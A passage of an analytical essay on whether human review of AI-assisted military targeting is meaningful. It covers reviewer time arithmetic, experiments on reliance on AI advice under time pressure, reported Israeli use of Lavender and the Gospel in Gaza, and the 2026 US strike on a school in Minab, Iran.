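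The deadline for a decision usually depends on the target. A decision to strike a mobile launcher is useless once the launcher has fired or driven off. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because ten people can't check one file ten times as fast as one person. Validating the target in advance would help more.

A queue forms when software proposes targets faster than reviewers can check them, even if none of the files are urgent. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and reviewers can finish 960 files. After a week, 280 files are waiting. The checks get worse only if somebody insists on clearing the queue and reviewers do it by reading faster. The force could instead add reviewers, drop the weakest proposals or let the files wait.

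A demand for more targets changes a reviewer's incentives. An officer with a whole afternoon for one file may still approve it if superiors count approvals. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that is inherent in a situation from time pressure that a command creates. Their example of the first is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives within 30 minutes. Their example of the second comes from press reports on Gaza, including the disputed accounts of 20-second checks. In those reports, an anonymous source complained that officers were judged by how many targets they generated. The paper adds that an officer who overrides the software takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who approves can blame the software.

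### Minutes per file

In an example with invented figures, software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, which would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Together the reviewers have 28,800 minutes, or an average of 28.8 for each proposed target. If each target needs three separate checks, such as by an intelligence specialist, a lawyer and a validating officer, each check gets 9.6 minutes on average.

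| Reviewers on duty | Reviewer-minutes per proposal | Minutes for each of three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.8 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

These figures assume that nobody eats, confers with a colleague or waits for a page to load.

Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to open recent imagery and compare it with the picture in the file, three to find out when the source last saw the place, and ten to look through footage for civilians, for a total of 17 minutes. With 20 reviewers on duty and one reviewer checking each proposal, that reviewer could finish all three tasks and have almost 12 minutes left to think. If three reviewers had to check each proposal independently, they would run out of time soon after starting on the footage. With five reviewers on duty, a single reviewer would have time only for the first two tasks, and if three had to check each proposal, none could finish comparing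 the images. If no recent image existed, getting one might take hours.

The software and the number of proposals are the same in every case, so whether the premise holds here depends on staffing and how many checks the procedure requires.

An average can also hide hurried cases. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 proposals arrive in the four hours before a dawn attack and need an answer before it starts. Twenty reviewers have 4,800 minutes between them in that time, or 12 minutes per proposal. The other 600 proposals get 40 minutes each. A spokesman could still truthfully report an average of 28.8 minutes, although 400 proposals got less than the 17 minutes a basic check takes.

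Reviewers can reasonably spend more time on some files than on others. If they spend two hours on each of 100 doubtful files, the other 900 still get more than 18 minutes each, and the extra time goes to the files that most need it. In the dawn attack, reviewers spend less time on some files because time is short, regardless of how doubtful those files are.

### What American figures count

The best-known staffing figures come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the corps's adoption of the Maven system. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A general quoted by MeriTalk (2024) said the original exercise ran machine learning on surveillance data to identify potential targets, then passed them digitally to a unit that could fire.

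According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, which cites Probasco, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The paper also says the corps cut the time needed by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 is 100 times 20, that factor may be the reduction in staff rather than in time.

The headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives that number as an hourly rate. But the report it quotes set a goal of 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, and one target can require several decisions, such as which munition to use and whether to grant permission. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each. That figure is based on a goal, though, and the comparison with Iraq doesn't show how many mistakes the smaller team caught.

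For the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the public figures mostly count targets struck. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported more than 2,000 in roughly the first week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper and CSIS can't be using the same measure, because Cooper's comparison implies that the US managed about half this scale in 2003, before Maven, while CSIS's implies that it could manage only a tenth.

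Other reports count different things or longer periods. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets* cites a Washington Post figure of roughly 900 missiles in the first 12 hours, but several missiles may hit one target. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the Americans had settled into a rate of 300 to 500 targets a day. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS estimate.

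These figures don't include how many targets software proposed, or how many of those the reviewers approved or rejected. The targets for a thousand strikes in one day can also be reviewed over many days beforehand. If staff had prepared the list over 60 days, even 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have had almost 29 hours for each target. Files prepared early can become outdated, which may have happened before the strike on a school in Minab.

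The later rate is more informative about wartime review, since the pre-war list was presumably running down by then. At 500 targets a day, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have about 58 minutes for each strike, and five would have about 14. If they rejected half of all proposals, they would have to examine two for every strike and would have half as long for each. But these reports don't give the actual number of reviewers, so the pace of the strikes alone isn't enough to show that the checks were too short.

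### What a deadline does to reliance on a machine

Reviewers who are short of time might approve more wrong targets, or they might reject whatever they can't check. Experiments with deadlines test which of these happens, but mostly on tasks that have little to do with war.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

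In the first experiment, with 359 people and no time limit, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed that answer about 80% of the time.

The second experiment had 485 participants and gave 228 of them 30 seconds for each puzzle. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) wrote that this limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The claim comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of the cases across their experiments where people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

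| Response to a wrong answer | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and found the right answer | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | 13.8% |

Some of these percentages are calculated from the changes the paper reports. The odds, which compare only the first two rows, rise from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, mainly because successful corrections became rarer. The share of people following the wrong answer hardly changed. The paper gives an odds ratio of 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the real effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

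The difference between the rows matters for targeting. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle still has to find the right one, but a reviewer who rejects a wrong target has stopped the strike, even without learning what the building really is. For a reviewer, the important row is therefore the first. The separate results of the second experiment even point slightly the other way, with people following wrong answers 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. (This 72.3% and the 80% in the table may differ because of how each treats people who ran out of time.)

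The time limit seemed to make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without it, they followed 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones. With it, they followed only 67.4% of right answers, a lower rate than for wrong ones. This change was not statistically significant, and some people may have run out of time. But if the effect is real, hurried reviewers would reject more correct targets without catching more incorrect ones.

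In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a small lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. A target reviewer has far stronger reasons to be careful, but may never find out whether a decision was right.

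A different experiment found a clearer effect on reliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of rules. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Some of the 316 participants in the main experiment saw a countdown showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per case, but they could take longer.

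When people saw the recommendation before answering, the countdown raised the share of inferior or wrong recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. When they had to answer first and could revise after seeing it, the share rose only from 36% to 44%. Seeing the recommendation first still helped accuracy, which fell under the countdown from 77% to 74%, compared with a fall from 66% to 51% for people working alone.

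In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked with a countdown kept working at much the same hurried pace after it disappeared. If target reviewers behave similarly, they may still rush during a quiet week that follows a busy one.

Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and others that seems to contradict the main result. Cao's participants answered before seeing advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Both findings would make sense if people in a hurry keep whichever answer comes first, their own or the machine's. A target profile often presents the machine's answer first, so a hurried reviewer would keep that one.

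Two further experiments suggest that time pressure does a little harm. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people given AI advice estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average agreement with the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people use advice less appropriately and slightly lowered their accuracy. Participants who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first answer but used the advice less well, so taking more time does not guarantee a better check.

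### Where the saved time goes

The strongest reply to the fourth premise is that software gives reviewers more time. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Manson that AI helped with the initial screening of data in the Iran campaign, which let analysts concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification". This is plausible, because software could fetch the latest image, show the date of each source and compare the coordinates with the no-strike list before anyone opened the file. Reviewers would otherwise have to spend time on these tasks themselves.

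The effect of faster software on human review depends on how the force uses the time saved. Suppose staff used to spend 50 minutes assembling a file and ten judging it, so that 20 people on duty around the clock could handle 480 files a day. Software then cuts the assembly to five minutes. The force could keep to 480 files a day and judge each one for 55 minutes, or it could keep judgment at ten minutes and handle 1,920 files. With 1,920 files, each would get as much thought as before, but if reviewers missed the same share of errors, there would be four times as many wrong strikes.

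In the cases with published figures, much of the efficiency gain seems to have gone into cutting staff, striking more targets and working faster. The 18th Airborne Corps did its targeting work with far fewer people. In the war with Iran, CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike many more targets, and *What is Human in Judgment?* describes information reaching commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". The chief executive of Palantir, the company behind Maven, also promotes it for its speed. Newsmax paraphrases him as saying that a system that cuts the time from detection to attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

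Hawkins could still be right, since a force can strike more targets and also check each one for longer if the software saves enough work. But he gave no figures for how long analysts spent verifying targets before and after the software was introduced.

Checking the software's output also takes time. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear early warning, where a faster alarm is supposed to give leaders longer to decide. Because a false alarm could start a war, someone has to check every alarm, which may use up the minutes the software saved. Most conventional targets allow more time than a missile warning does, but checking still reduces the time saved. If software saves 45 minutes of searching and its output takes 20 minutes to check, the net saving is 25 minutes.

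Speed can also encourage people to replace judgment with a number. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, gives the example of the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset figure for expected civilian deaths. People can compare an estimate with that figure in seconds, which is faster than deciding whether those deaths would be excessive for the particular target.

If the saved time had gone into better checks, civilian harm might have fallen. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in American operations in Somalia, and reported that harm increased after the technology arrived. This is only weak evidence about human review, because civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and where fighters hide.

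## Lavender and the Gospel: disputed accounts of human checking in Gaza

An Israeli officer in the Gaza war said he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom software had marked. This is the best-known claim that reviewers hardly looked at their targets. The Israeli military says its analysts examine every target independently. Anonymous soldiers and officers provided most of the evidence against the military's account, which is supported mainly by official statements about procedure.

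Journalists have published three main investigations. *A mass assassination factory*, published by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published by the same two outlets, drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024). Some people may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the articles isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

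### What each system reportedly produced

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks and proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. According to the Post, one of its algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer puts those that pass into a "target bank" for later strikes. +972 Magazine's sources say the Gospel also recommends attacks on the homes of suspected militants. A reviewer of such a recommendation has to check both whether the person is a militant and whether the building is his home.

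The Israeli military has advertised the Gospel's speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new "machine" produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In November 2023 the military said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

Lavender proposes people as targets. Abraham's sources said that the military trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be members. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked selected people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. On this account, staff would use Lavender when nominating a target and "Where's Daddy?" shortly before the attack. The Post describes the tools as less separate, with various algorithms feeding estimates into the Gospel, which analysts queried.

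Before the war, Abraham's sources said, the military attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers worked through the evidence on each of them. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the military made members of Hamas's military wing of any rank targets. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, most of whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. The military turned to Lavender to find them.

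### 37,000 people and an error rate of 10%

Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer whom he calls B., described this as the peak and said the number changed with the threshold for marking someone. Nobody in the article claims that the military attacked everyone marked.

The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence on each person, according to the sources.

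If one mark in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The main problem with that estimate is that, according to B., officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and the 90% accuracy figure would no longer apply there. Sample size is a smaller problem, since with 300 people in the sample, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 87% to 93%.

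It's also unclear what the staff counted as a correct identification. Abraham first describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, then concludes that 10% of the people marked did not belong to its military wing. If the staff counted clerks in Hamas ministries as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people marked were outside the military wing.

The 10% figure also doesn't measure the error rate of the strikes. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the military then bombed that person at home. The staff who checked the sample would have missed many of these cases if they checked only whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas.

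### What the 20-second check consisted of

The figure of 20 seconds also comes from B. He used the time to check that a person the software had marked as a junior militant was male, which he could usually tell from a voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a female voice meant that the software was probably wrong. If the voice was male, the strike could go ahead, subject to an estimate of the harm to civilians. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

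This check can catch a woman on the list but not a male nurse, a namesake or a brother who has borrowed the phone. More time would not have helped, because the reviewer was only checking whether the target was male. The check was short because hearing a voice takes a few seconds. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and even 90 would have taken him only half an hour, so he doesn't seem to have been rushing through a queue at this stage.

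The Post reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours in the early days of the war, when about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Post in *What is Human in Judgment?* and think the account of checks lasting seconds is probably wrong. They point instead to the rules that commanders set.

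They are probably right that 20 seconds was not typical of all vetting. But the Post's range covers buildings as well as people, and other parts of its article support B. Two people told the Post that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. The article therefore doesn't refute B.'s account of how he handled junior suspects, and the relaxed rules it describes partly explain that account.

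The Post also describes a check that Abraham's sources don't mention. The military obtained photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could have caught the error involving the brother with the borrowed phone. But the soldier told the Post that some colleagues worried nobody had confirmed the men were still active members.

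### The civilians in the house

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders. B. remembered the limit falling from 15 to five and then rising again. The Post cites a figure of about 15 from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the newspaper that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant.

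Officers could apply such a limit only if they knew who was in the house. The later part of Abraham's article, which Green Social Thought reposted, describes software that took the number of people living in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. Under a limit of five, officers could bomb it even if all ten had stayed and relatives had moved in with them. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The Post's sources describe a more detailed method, which used drone footage and phone signals to count the people in an area.

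A target could also leave the house before the strike. In one case described in the reposted text, staff understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. He had moved by then, and two other families with children were in the building. Sources also said that the military stopped checking whom its strikes had killed when the targets were junior suspects. Reviewers who never learn that a strike hit the wrong house have little reason to trust the software less.

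### The Israeli position

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian, which had published the Lavender story at the same time. The IDF said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It also said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions and any further restrictions.

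The reply also denies that officers applied a fixed limit on civilian deaths. It says that procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected harm for every target, and that the military does not strike if the harm would be excessive. According to the reply, most of the military's munitions are precision-guided, the military chooses them with nearby civilians in mind, and Hamas uses civilians as human shields. The military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

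In the process Opinio Juris describes, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send them back. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations. The military also told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

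Much of this is plausible. An army could well use a database to gather reports on a suspect and still investigate him properly. But the reply mostly describes what directives require, while the officers describe what they did, and both could be accurate. The reply also says that the military's legal policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war, but this doesn't address the Post's report that analysts needed less evidence than before to put a particular person in that category.

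The military's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but people made the final decisions. He was talking about a tool first used in 2021 and did not call it Lavender. Still, three people told the Post that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group. The military may be using "database" to mean the place where the scores are stored, or it may not consider a score a prediction.

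### Where the accounts conflict

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF | People quoted by The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender gives the analyst | A rating from 1 to 100 | Cross-referenced intelligence, with no prediction | A percentage score |
| Check on a junior suspect | Whether he is male | Independent examination by an analyst | One human-derived source; sometimes only his sex, or nothing |
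| Time | About 20 seconds, from one officer | Not given | Three minutes to five hours for vetting in general |
| Civilian harm | Fixed limits | Individual assessment | Software estimates; commanders accepted the deaths of relatives |

In all three versions, software organises the intelligence and a person gives formal approval. Abraham's sources also agreed with the military that Hamas places military assets among civilians, and one of them called it clearly lawful to kill a Hamas soldier. The dispute is over how much anyone had to check before bombing his house.

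Abraham's sources also disagree with each other. One, E., said in the text reposted by Green Social Thought that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and some weeks later added to the tracking system everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right about the dates, the mass strikes were ending when the military gave its approval, and far fewer people may have been killed on the basis of a voice check. The sources may have served in different units, or E. may have misremembered.

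Internal records could settle much of this. The written approval for using Lavender, if there was one, would show what officers had to check, from what date and for which ranks. The files from the sample would show what counted as a correct identification and at what threshold. Access logs could show whether analysts opened the underlying reports before approving a name, and target folders would show whether a lawyer had seen the name. Records of who died would be harder to obtain if the military did stop checking after strikes on junior suspects.

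Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reported Israeli practice as a case study and argue that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Because their legal analysis is about the reported use of the systems, it can't settle the factual dispute.

Reporting on the Israeli military's dealings with technology companies has raised the possibility that reviewers also received text written by language models. According to the London Review of Books' *Militarised AI*, Google gave the military access to its Gemini assistant, which the military wanted to adapt to sift text or audio and recommend operations. Microsoft let the military increase its use of GPT-4, another language model, twenty-fold. The military could have used these models for other tasks, such as translation or office work, so neither fact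 shows that a language model proposed a target.

### Facts, time and the choice of targets

The military accepts the argument's first premise, that someone has to establish the facts of the particular case, and says its directives require this.

The evidence for the second premise, that the profile lacks those facts, is mixed. According to the Post, senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, but an individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. In Abraham's account, too, raw intelligence existed, but officers were not required to read it. So opacity was not their main obstacle, although the data behind a score might have shown only whom a man called and how often he moved.

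The fourth premise, that there was no time, seems strong based on what the officers said. B. said superiors "really shouted" for more targets. Another source argued that in war there is no time to build a case against everyone, and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

A rough calculation makes the shortage of time look less severe. Half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours. If the 300 soldiers at the target centre worked eight-hour shifts, 100 would be on duty at any time, and they could finish in about eight days. If only a quarter of them vetted names, it would take about a month. The soldiers had other work, and half an hour might be too little to investigate a man properly, but the military could have started with the strongest cases. According to Abraham, time was short largely because commanders wanted to attack thousands of low-ranking men at once.

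### Deference and orders to accept

Gaza is a weaker example of deference, the third premise, than the 20-second approvals make it seem. Suppose two analysts approve the same wrong name. The first could have opened the intercepts but didn't, because the software is usually right. The second was told to check only the man's voice, and did so correctly. Both appear in the log as quick approvals, but only the first analyst showed automation bias. The second followed a policy of accepting the software's output, and might have rejected the name if the rules had let him open the intercepts.

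Abraham's sources said that officers had no duty to find out why Lavender had marked somebody, and that the military essentially asked them to treat its output as an order. One source said the protocol was to accept a name without knowing whether the machine was right, because "statistically it's fine". Experiments on how readily pilots or cadets trust advice are weak evidence about officers who work under such a rule.

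B.'s account also suggests that operators personally trusted the system. He said that he and his colleagues checked more at first and relied on the system once it had mostly been right, which is how automation bias often develops. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for using software in an army full of grieving people, but it doesn't justify checking only a target's voice unless the software was reliable enough to need no other check.

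The published accounts don't establish what "no requirement to check" usually meant in practice. If an officer could read the intelligence on a suspect and reject him without getting into trouble, those who never did so were deferring to the system, and the policy merely made this easy. If a superior would have overruled the officer or demanded a replacement by the evening, the officer's own trust in the system hardly mattered. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, so at least some officers had considerable discretion to add targets.

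The commanders who approved the lists may have relied too much on Lavender, for instance by assuming that one sample's result still held at lower thresholds. Or they may have understood the error rate and accepted it. The source who thought junior militants were not worth the manpower was willing to risk attacking the wrong people and "to live with it". A person can decide how many wrongful deaths to tolerate without overestimating the machine's accuracy.

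Review of the junior men on Lavender's list was nominal if Abraham's sources are right, even if no individual analyst was biased, but not if analysts followed the directives that the military describes. The Post's account suggests that whether review was nominal varied by unit and by week.

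## United States operations in 2026: the Minab school and the Chinese ship

During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces twice acted on incorrect information. On the first day, they fired missiles at a primary school with children inside; their records classed the building as part of a naval base. That spring, they prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials discovered that the report was wrong shortly before the operation. The Pentagon has published no findings on either case, so most of the details come from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

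### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System merges more than 150 data feeds, and staff use it to choose targets and direct operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Maven comes after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews of a target, so a lawyer or commander probably judges the target largely from what Maven displays.

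Staff also use Maven to draw up target lists. In earlier wars they spent hours on a list, partly because they had to work out how each target would serve the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that staff did much of this work in several minutes before the attack on Iran.

Recommending a target can mean proposing that an unknown building in a satellite image is a military site, or it can mean recommending which sites to hit on the first day from a list that people have already classified as military. Software that only ranks the listed sites does not check their classification, so it can recommend a wrongly classified building even when it works correctly.

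Claude, the language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. About as many targets were struck that day. If both figures were right and referred to the same targets, reviewers rejected almost none of them. It seems at least as likely that someone mistook the number of strikes for the number of suggestions. Claude could also have summarised reports or answered staff questions, and no public account shows what it produced about Minab.

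### How a school remained on file as a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, occupies a building that once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' naval branch. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, dates the building's separation from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. In those years the Iranians put up a fence, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had a website. The rest of the compound remained a naval base, which the United States could lawfully attack.

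The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commands, still classed the building as part of the base. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and logged comments on them, Bloomberg reported in June 2026. But the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the main database staff use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody corrected the entry.

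That database dates from the 1980s, depends heavily on manually entered updates, and has never been linked to at least two other intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out the old system's long-standing deficiencies.

The American government therefore had the decisive fact, or at least a strong hint of it, for about seven years. Someone had written down a readable observation where the people choosing targets would not see it. Opacity, in the sense of an untraceable calculation, did not cause them to miss it.

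The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The Los Angeles Times describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. If both dates are right, even the outdated imagery should have led a careful reviewer to ask questions. The military's image may have been less clear, or the reported age may be only approximate. Or perhaps nobody looked closely because the file already described the building as a naval facility. That would be anchoring or confirmation bias, based on a label that came from people.

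### The checks before the strike

US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the strike, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting, the optional check of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon programme behind Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades, and that in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

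Vetting might not have saved the school. Specialists who consulted the same database would have found the same classification and might have confirmed it. To notice the error, they would have had to open the analyst's tool or a good image.

Just Security argues that a legal review based on the old data also would not have exposed the error. A lawyer whose file lists a building as a naval facility may correctly advise that naval facilities are lawful targets. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had kept those specialists out of the planning.

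CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

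These warnings apparently concerned the age of the intelligence, and none is reported to have identified the building as a school. The analyst's specific remarks from 2019 never reached the people who approved the strike. The warnings they did receive may have been too general to single out this building, since a commander who learns that hundreds of files are old can infer that some are probably wrong but not which ones.

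That is still a good reason to check, and checking would not have taken long. Suppose all 1,000 targets for the first day carried such a warning, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with a recent satellite image. The list would take 500 hours, or a little over three working days for 20 analysts. If four minutes were enough to spot an obvious change such as a playground, ten analysts could finish in under seven hours. These times are invented and assume that recent images were already in the archive. But the school had looked like a school for years, so even an image from the previous summer would have been enough.

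The administration's demand for an overwhelming assault in the last days of February shortened the time for finalising targets, according to the Los Angeles Times. Staff can check fixed buildings before anyone sets a date, even if commanders could argue that delaying the assault would have lost them the element of surprise.

### The attack and the dead

The missiles hit the school during lessons on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security reports three. After the first hit, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to come and collect them, and the next missile hit that room.

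Accounts also differ on the time between the strikes. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali of Reuters, cites a munitions researcher who thought images and videos suggested that the school and the base were hit simultaneously or nearly so. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The difference matters for the duty to call off a mistaken attack, because nobody could have done so within a few seconds, but in 40 minutes someone watching the site might have seen children or parents.

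The death toll is disputed too. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a teacher, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen. Just Security gives at least 165 dead, and the Los Angeles Times more than 150, including at least 123 children.

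An Iranian-American journalist quoted by Fox News in March objected that every figure came from the Iranian authorities. She also said that the pupils were children of the Guard Corps' naval personnel, and took this as evidence that Iran was using civilians as shields. Their parents' jobs would not have made the children lawful targets or made the building a military target.

### The unpublished investigation

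Within a week of the strike, American staff had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence in a third stage. Three sources told Cohen that the military had not ordered this stage by early July, although it almost always does so right after a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, had replaced it.

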